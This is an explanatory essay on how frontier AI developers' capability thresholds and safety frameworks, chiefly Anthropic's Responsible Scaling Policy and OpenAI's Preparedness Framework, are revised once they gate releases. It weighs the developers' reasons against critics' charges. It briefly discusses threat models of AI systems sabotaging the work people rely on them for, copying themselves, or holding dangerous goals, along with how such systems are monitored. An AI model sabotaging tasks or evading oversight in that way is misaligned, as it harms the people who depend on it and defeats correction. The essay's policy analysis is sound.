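# How safety thresholds for frontier AI change once they decide model releases

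## How capability thresholds came to decide model releases

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which model capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Such policies come mainly from the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI safety non-profit METR, lists the dangers these companies name most often: a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or it could automate AI research at the level of a human expert.

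Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger protections or a halt. A threshold becomes a gate when the developer's finding that a model is above or below it determines whether the company may train the model further, let its own staff use it, or release it.

At first the thresholds had little effect on releases. As late as April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that even its most advanced models, with all protections removed, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Three months later it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated "High" for biological risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). From then on the thresholds applied to actual products, so a company that changed one was changing a rule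 about something it wanted to sell.

### The founding documents

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind that September. Version 2.2 of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic groups those measures into AI Safety Levels, which become stricter as models become more capable. A model that reaches a capability threshold has to move up a level.

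OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later. It graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with protections in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. The company called its estimates of the levels "speculative" and expected to refine them, so a changed threshold is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

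At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for calling off a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk.

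### One gate from end to end

A gate has six parts: a harm the developer fears, a capability threshold, a test that stands in for the threshold, a cut-off score on the test, a consequence, and a person or body that decides. The cybersecurity rules in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contain all six, although one is hard for outsiders to see.

OpenAI's framework starts by defining the harm it covers. It is limited to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In cybersecurity, OpenAI fears two versions of this. A model might let attackers carry out far more attacks of kinds they already know, upsetting the balance between attack and defence. Or it might let a single actor use new methods to break into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

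Each fear has its own capability threshold. A model counts as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model counts as Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also counts as Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

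No laboratory can directly measure whether a model would shift the balance between attackers and defenders, so OpenAI tests related capabilities. It runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model the framework covers, and it can order slower "deep dives", such as trials by human experts or outside evaluators. One common cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. According to Axios, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The company then announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High.

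A reader of the framework cannot tell whether 76% is above or below the cut-off. OpenAI commits to "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold, but the framework gives no figure for cybersecurity. The final determination rests not only on scores but also on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including doubts about the test itself. That is sensible while the science of measurement is young, but it also means that the standard OpenAI applies in practice can diverge from the published framework without anyone outside noticing.

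A model rated High needs security controls against theft, safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it partly controls how long the halt lasts, though elsewhere the framework also requires that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

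OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Leadership appoints the group's members and can act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. Anthropic had a similar arrangement in version 2.2 of its policy. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided, then informed the board before going ahead.

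OpenAI's model Astra went through this whole chain in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in the model. By 1 September OpenAI had run more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company released Astra two days later with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections. In between, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. The Critical rating changed what OpenAI had to do before releasing Astra but did not prevent the release.

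### How a low score clears a model

OpenAI's statement in August that it "cannot rule out" a capability reflects how developers test models for dangerous capabilities. Proving that a model could help cause a catastrophe is difficult, and waiting for proof is dangerous, so developers use rule-out tests, which set a task easier than the one they worry about. If a model fails the easier task, it is very unlikely to manage the harder one, and the developer clears it.

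Anthropic built version 2.2 of its policy around this logic. It had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, or else act as though the model had passed it. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. To rule that out, Anthropic accepted a much easier checkpoint: whether the model could do, on its own, a wide range of software engineering tasks that last two to eight hours. Failing this test shows that a model is below the threshold, but passing it doesn't show whether the model has reached the threshold. If a model passes, the developer can apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution, build a harder test, or argue from other evidence that the model is still safe. Anthropic foresaw this difficulty, noting that there might be a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold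 but it could not exclude the risk.

A rule-out test is only as reliable as its elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. Elicitation includes well-chosen prompts, extra training, computing time, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. OpenAI undertakes to test at the model's highest settings, with the best available scaffolding, on a version that almost never refuses a request. It still treats any single result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better technique. Where a low score clears a product for release, testers have an incentive to put less effort into elicitation.

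Safeguards are the protections a framework requires once a model has reached a threshold or the developer cannot rule out that it has. Some limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask for, banning accounts, and restricting the riskiest functions to vetted customers. Others secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can remove the refusals.

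A developer's own staff or systems can use a model extensively before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A framework that requires review only at public launch doesn't cover internal deployment. This gap matters most for a model that could speed up AI research, because it can do so without ever being released.

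### What a revision can change

When a developer revises its framework, it can change four things. It can tighten one while loosening another, so whether the framework has become "weaker" rarely has a simple answer.

| What changes | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of the threshold | A lower level of ability triggers the rule, or the rule covers more kinds of harm | Only a higher level triggers it, or a kind of harm drops out |
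| The test and its cut-off | Testers try harder to bring out the ability, or a lower score raises the alarm | Testers try less hard, or a model can score higher and still pass |
| The consequence of crossing | A halt, or safeguards before internal use | Safeguards only at release, or a duty merely to consider them |
| Who decides and what the developer discloses | Outsiders check the evidence, and the developer publishes scores with cut-offs | Executives decide alone and publish a conclusion |

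A revision can make a release threshold stricter without making it better. It improves the threshold if the test result tracks the feared harm more closely or if outsiders can check the result more easily. It weakens the threshold if an equally dangerous model would now face fewer or vaguer requirements. Suppose a developer raises its cut-off after finding that it catches models that pose no real danger. The new rule is looser, but it identifies dangerous models more accurately. Whether the change is entirely good depends on the evidence that the old cut-off was wrong, and on whether the developer would have looked for that evidence without a product waiting to be released.

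When OpenAI reworded its definition of Critical cyber capability, it made the threshold possible to test but gave itself more room to interpret the result. The 2023 definition required working zero-day exploits "across all software projects". Taken literally, no model might ever do that, and no tester could confirm that one had. The 2025 wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is on its face easier to reach, so the halt should come sooner, and Astra reached it. But the framework gives no fixed meaning to "many", "hardened" or "critical".

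A change to the way OpenAI judges its safeguards also has an advantage and a drawback. Under the 2023 rules, the company reran its capability tests with the safeguards in place, and the score had to fall to medium before release. In 2025 OpenAI called this method "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. The criticism was fair, because a model that refuses every test question will score low regardless of what a determined attacker might get out of it. But the old rule set a fixed limit on the score, while under the new one the company's leadership decides, on the advisory group's recommendation, whether the remaining risk is small enough.

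Sometimes a rule moves from one document to another. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for "harmful manipulation". Anyone who compares only the old and new versions of the Preparedness Framework will see a loss of coverage and miss this tier. They will also miss the harder question of whether the tier has consequences as firm as those of the old rule.

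There are three main explanations for why the thresholds keep changing. Developers say they are learning, since early thresholds were guesses and better evidence calls for better rules. If they are right, revisions should both tighten and loosen the rules, and should have little to do with launch dates. Critics say companies loosen the rules once the rules begin to constrain them. In that case, revisions should make release easier and cluster around the models that need them. The third explanation, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that any measure becomes less reliable when people use it to decide what can go ahead, because they start to work towards the measure and the models become too capable for the tests. If so, the tests should stop being informative even at a company that never changes the wording of its thresholds.

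## The developers' case for revising thresholds

Developers defend changes to their thresholds with two arguments. The first is that they wrote the early rules before anyone could measure the capabilities in question, and have since learned that some of those rules were wrong. The second is that a developer that stops on its own lets less careful companies take the lead, so some thresholds can work only if every developer adopts them. Anthropic made both arguments in February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pledge not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

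The fullest defence of that decision is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He is hardly neutral, but he writes in a personal capacity and is open about what he thinks went wrong.

### Learning from the first rules

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were "essentially chat interfaces". The company defined the safeguards for the next level of capability in detail and left those for higher levels largely undefined, expecting to define them later. It hoped the policy would force its own staff to build safeguards in time and encourage rivals to adopt similar rules. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear enough event to persuade governments and other companies to act.

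Anthropic (2026) judged that the pressure on its own staff had worked. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the third of its AI Safety Levels, it built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. The ASL-3 protections took effect in May 2025. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have made its models so hard to trick without something like the policy, because the work involved many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into live products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Karnofsky is less sure that the result justified all the effort.

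Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would reach early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world.

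Some early rules also tied safeguards to the wrong trigger. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for ASL-3 protections once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that these abilities, at the level it had specified, didn't need such protections and should prompt further testing instead. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

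Other changes are harder to classify. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve their methods. The explanation is plausible, but the change was also convenient, because Anthropic had just missed the three-month deadline by three days, as it admits in its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026).

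Karnofsky's most serious complaint is that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgment. Under version 2.2, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to stop or slow down, because it had no realistic way to provide the required security in time. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he expects it to assess risk more honestly if a worrying finding no longer has such severe consequences.

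This testimony is valuable because companies rarely admit to such pressure, but it supports more than one remedy. If staff are tempted to slant a finding because of its consequences for the company, the company can remove those consequences or have someone else make the finding. Version 3.0 relies much more on the first remedy.

OpenAI gave similar reasons for revising its framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the changes to the company's own testing and to advice from outside experts. OpenAI had also begun to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, argues more generally that developers are writing rules for dangers that have not yet appeared, so they need to be able to add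 or amend the risks those rules cover as their understanding improves.

The obvious objection is that learning should tighten rules about as often as it loosens them, because if the first thresholds were honest guesses, some should have been too lax. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate, one reader said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to go as far as "removing if-then commitments entirely", meaning the promises that tie safeguards to thresholds. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected drastic changes, because other large projects he had worked on ended up almost unrecognisable from the original pitch.

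A better reply is that early thresholds may have been too cautious. Anthropic set at least one as a stopgap, to have some rule in place while it worked out the real dangers. If developers chose others just as cautiously, better evidence would loosen more thresholds than it tightened. This argument works for the self-copying threshold, where Anthropic concluded that the abilities were less dangerous than it had feared. It doesn't work for biology, where the company still can't tell how dangerous its models are. That uncertainty is a reason to build a better test, but it doesn't show that the threshold is in the wrong place, let alone that the company should be free to carry on after crossing it. To justify dropping the pledge, Anthropic needs the argument from competition.

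### Why not stop alone?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

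The argument depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. Anthropic could meet the requirements of ASL-3, but the levels above it would probably have required the company to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest grade of such security "currently not possible". Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of models reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the models by then without a pause, possibly one lasting years, or restrictions with much the same effect. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

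Karnofsky thinks that in today's political climate, a lone pause would make people less alarmed about AI, contrary to what some had hoped. There may be a long period in which a developer cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot persuade anyone else that it is dangerous. He expects that a developer that paused during that period would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opening. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, similarly told TIME, in remarks that Futurism reported, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

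OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

The danger in all such provisions is what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If every developer counts only the risk it adds to what others have already created, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total keeps rising. But a developer that holds itself to a fixed standard may fall behind laxer rivals, and the Forum leaves this problem open.

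A sceptic will also ask why it took until 2026 to recognise that AI companies compete, since the race was already obvious in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The best answer is that the people who designed these policies recognised it at the time. METR's 2023 introduction, which Karnofsky quotes at length, suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

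Anthropic had an escape clause too. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. It would then press the US government to act.

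The pledge was always conditional on paper, but many people understood it as unconditional. Another LessWrong commenter reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, though he says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. The escape clause shows that Anthropic was not naive, but it strengthens the complaint about candour, because the company had the caveat in writing and let people overlook it.

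Karnofsky fears that if Anthropic kept the pledge and invoked the clause when the time came, other developers would conclude that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient, and that nobody would be alarmed. Williams and Freund, researchers at the governance institute GovAI, add that the clause would give Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. That incentive remains in version 3.0, which still allows Anthropic to justify going ahead by comparing itself with its rivals, though if the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, must now both approve.

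### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability or use | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
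| Helping expert-backed teams to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, raising the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |
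| Automating research, so that two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace fit into one | Pursue ambitious security projects, monitor all critical development work, and publish risk reports that an outsider has reviewed | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it says it cannot guarantee that level of safety on its own. Anthropic says the right-hand column describes what it would take to keep catastrophic risk low. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that anything less must be insufficient. He also asks who decides whether an argument is strong. Anthropic would like independent bodies to decide eventually, but for now it judges its own arguments, and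 Mowshowitz points out that a company can always convince itself if it wants to badly enough.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has that lead. If all its serious competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. Mowshowitz points out that this leaves out the most likely situation, a close race against a company with weaker safeguards. Anthropic later added that it remained free to pause at any time. By version 3.4, in July 2026, it wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this statement of intent doesn't restore the old obligation.

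To keep up the pressure on its own staff, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments". One goal is to find more weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to provide much of the motivation that the threat of a pause used to provide. He compares the change to a runner who goes faster chasing a personal best than chasing the world record. By April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched its experimental security projects and finished an internal report on data retention, meeting two of its goals. Both are progress, although starting a security project is much easier than making the models secure.

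The other new instrument is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The report covers released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and in it Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic also commits to disclosing when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose just as much. This keeps part of METR's earlier idea that a developer should admit when it is proceeding despite the danger.

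Anthropic doesn't have to publish a risk report before a release, but it must publish an update when it releases a significantly more capable model. Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the policy can now block a deployment. Karnofsky sees this as an advantage, because staff can describe the risk frankly when no conclusion they reach will stop a release. Version 3.0 required outside review only when a report covered models able to automate research and left out important information. Anthropic tightened this a little in April 2026 by giving the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

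Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they valued the new information about internal models. They also stress that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. Their main worry is that other companies may copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports. They add that if competition really is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

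### What the developers' case predicts

If developers revise thresholds because they have learned more, they should loosen a rule only after finding evidence that it flagged harmless models or misdirected effort. When the evidence is unclear, they should improve the test and keep the safeguard. They should also tighten rules when they discover new dangers, even if a launch is near.

The competition argument implies instead that developers will keep the safeguards that burden them little and loosen only those that would make them fall behind. They would tighten again when rivals improve or when they pull clearly ahead. They would revise a burdensome threshold either well before it constrained them or after a rival did something specific that they could point to. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before reaching the higher levels, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February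 2025, a year before it took effect. Outsiders can't check when an internal debate began, but they can compare the date of a revision with the developer's test results at the time.

Critics also expect companies to loosen expensive rules, so the direction of a change reveals little by itself about a company's reasons. Whether the company explains the change is better evidence. A developer that has learned something can say what it learned, and one that feels trapped by competition has good reason to tell governments and rivals. Anthropic publicly explained its change to the pause pledge at length. But it also dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with its references to cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to lead to catastrophe, which would be a good reason for the change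 and could have been stated in one sentence.

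## The critics' case that thresholds give way when they bind

The company that builds a model also writes the rule that could stop it, runs the test and decides what the result means. While models are weak, a strict rule barely restricts the company and earns it some goodwill. Later, when a valuable model is ready, a strict reading of the rule would delay it. Critics expect the company to then rewrite the rule, interpret it loosely or judge that the model falls below the threshold, and usually no outsider can overrule the company.

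The argument doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. Thresholds leave room for judgement, and people who have spent a year on a model and think their company is more careful than its rivals will find a lenient reading of them more persuasive than if a competitor had proposed it. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the integrity of Anthropic's staff was "no match for the forces" testing it. Karnofsky, an insider, described the same pressure, though he thinks his colleagues withstood it.

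### The conflict of interest

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, makes the broadest version of the argument. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group by Brittney Gallagher, reports that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. Gallagher describes three ways this happens. A company can interpret its rule narrowly, as OpenAI did when it defended its release of a coding model by calling its framework's wording "ambiguous". It can release a model that appears to break the rule, as xAI did. Or it can change the rule, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its policy. Only the third shows up in a comparison of old and new policy texts, so a count of revisions will miss the first two.

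Gallagher credits Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht with predicting this in July 2024. They argued that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because a frontier developer needs billions of dollars from investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded to promote safety must therefore act much like any other business to stay at the frontier. Taken literally, this argument is too strong, because Anthropic did pay for classifiers that annoyed some of its customers. It is more plausible that companies will pay for safeguards that let them release a model but will abandon rules that would prevent a release.

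Gallagher of The Midas Project writes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone and not to its competitors. Anthropic's own explanation is similar, but the company responded by making its promise more flexible, while Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards.

The Midas Project looks for broken commitments, so its list can't show how often companies break them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades developers, also found that companies had backed away from commitments. The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned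 on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their finding about the pause commitments is still easy to check, because the companies publish their policies.

### Rules too vague to break

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that compares developers' safety practices. His main complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is that the framework isn't strong enough to constrain OpenAI, so the company doesn't need to soften it. The 2025 version requires safeguards for a High model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which he considers almost meaningless because the same words could apply to any level of danger. The biological threshold is also unclear, since it refers to meaningful help for novices but doesn't specify whether that means one novice in ten thousand or all of them.

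Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, points out that OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests he examined. OpenAI still placed the model below its High threshold, without explaining why or saying what result would have led to a High rating. Writing in June 2025, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much effect on companies' decisions. The following month, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk, so he was probably too pessimistic about whether a company would ever declare that a model had reached a threshold. His complaint that outsiders can't predict when a company will do so still stands.

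Stein-Perlman reviewed the second version of Anthropic's policy in 2024, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, and applied what he calls the LeCun test, after the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. To pass, a policy must still be good enough if another company adopts it and puts someone unconvinced of the danger in charge. He thought Anthropic's policy failed, partly because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were adequate. Karnofsky has since rejected passing this test as a goal. He thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to write rules that would work in a company where no one cared about safety, and that these policies work mainly through staff who take them seriously. If he is right, outsiders have to judge the staff as well as the policy, and that is much of what the critics object to.

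Vague rules also cause trouble for critics, because they make accusations harder to prove or dismiss. In the same review, Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of wrongly describing one of its thresholds as a mere warning line. An Anthropic researcher disputed this, and another reader went through the policy and concluded that its wording was confusing but Anthropic had not clearly changed the rule. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation and apologised.

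He also came to accept that a company shouldn't commit to detailed safeguards before it knows which ones will work. He now prefers commitments about how the company will make decisions, though he thinks strong commitments of this kind require outside auditors.

### Policies as advance notice

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a narrower argument about timing. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing that ASL-3 protections were in place. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025) accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute".

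A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum defended late changes. When a risk is poorly understood in advance, a company learns most about it as the decision approaches and may reasonably conclude that a lower bar will do, so even an unbiased company would sometimes change its policy late. Greenblatt replied that much of the point of publishing a policy is to let people criticise it and press for a better one before the company has to apply it. A last-minute change may not leave outsiders enough time to understand it and respond. He accepted that a reasonable company might occasionally make one, but thought it should count against the company by default, particularly if the company gave no good explanation. The reader found this fairly convincing and suggested a period for public comment before any change takes effect.

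The critics' most useful argument is that changing a threshold just before a launch deprives outsiders of warning. It is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on whether the new rule is worse. It also implies that a company does less harm by announcing a large retreat well in advance than by making a small one just before a launch.

Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, but his concern is honesty. He credits Anthropic with more integrity for abandoning its pause pledge openly than if it had silently changed the policy before a release. But he still thinks the company should face consequences, because people relied on the pledge and will find it harder to trust the next one. He fears that other developers will also become less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

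He was harsher about OpenAI. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he notes that the company revised its framework right before releasing o3, and he warns readers not to rely on its list of changes, which he calls incomplete. He expects that OpenAI's leadership would be free to change the requirements, and then ignore them, if they ever got in its way. He does credit OpenAI for making clear that the framework doesn't bind the company.

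### How organisations drift from their rules

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how careful people came to accept a danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, so flights continued, and each safe return made the next judgement easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that most of those involved had followed the procedures while their idea of an acceptable risk gradually shifted.

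If AI companies are drifting in this way, their thresholds will probably loosen in many small steps, each with a respectable technical reason. Companies will probably spread the steps over several models rather than rush them through before one launch, and record them openly because staff see nothing to hide. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*, METR director Chris Painter liked the emphasis on openness in version 3.0 but worried that its flexibility could have a similar "frog-boiling" effect. AI companies may be more prone to this than NASA was. Shuttle engineers could inspect a damaged seal, but a developer whose release passes without disaster may not know whether the safeguards worked or nobody dangerous tried to get past them.

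The written rules may also never have been closely connected to the daily work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them to. When following the rules would disrupt the work, an organisation may keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. Nils Brunsson took the idea further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), arguing that an organisation facing incompatible demands can satisfy some people with what it says and others with what it does, so strict language may even make lax behaviour easier.

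Decoupling predicts that a framework can stay strict on paper, or become more impressive, while the company's practice diverges from it. Inspection should be the framework's weakest part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, and one of its findings fits this prediction, since seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study concludes that the frameworks may work better for developing a company's own risk management than for letting outsiders hold it to account. But a company may have internal auditors that its framework doesn't mention, and even a real gap could reflect immature procedures rather than decoupling.

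OpenAI's 2023 framework provides a clearer example. In it, OpenAI promised independent audits of test results, and tests on versions of each model that it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ignored both promises. The 2025 version calls for outside evaluation only when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, which Stein-Perlman considers weaker but more honest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models and, as Fortune (2025) reported, accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". If Stein-Perlman is right, OpenAI's lapse came before the revision, which weakened the promise but changed little in practice.

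Gallagher describes a similar split at Anthropic. Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers this legally binding document much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. This looks like decoupling, though any company might write more cautiously when breaking a promise could lead to a fine.

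### The developers' replies

Developers can answer the charge of secrecy by pointing to what they published. Anthropic lists every version of its policy with its date, and Greenblatt himself praised the company for explaining its changes. A critical article, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, was later corrected to say that a marked-up document linked from Anthropic's updates page did discuss a change the author had thought undisclosed. Publication doesn't address Greenblatt's complaint about timing, however, because a company can publish a change and still leave people no time to respond.

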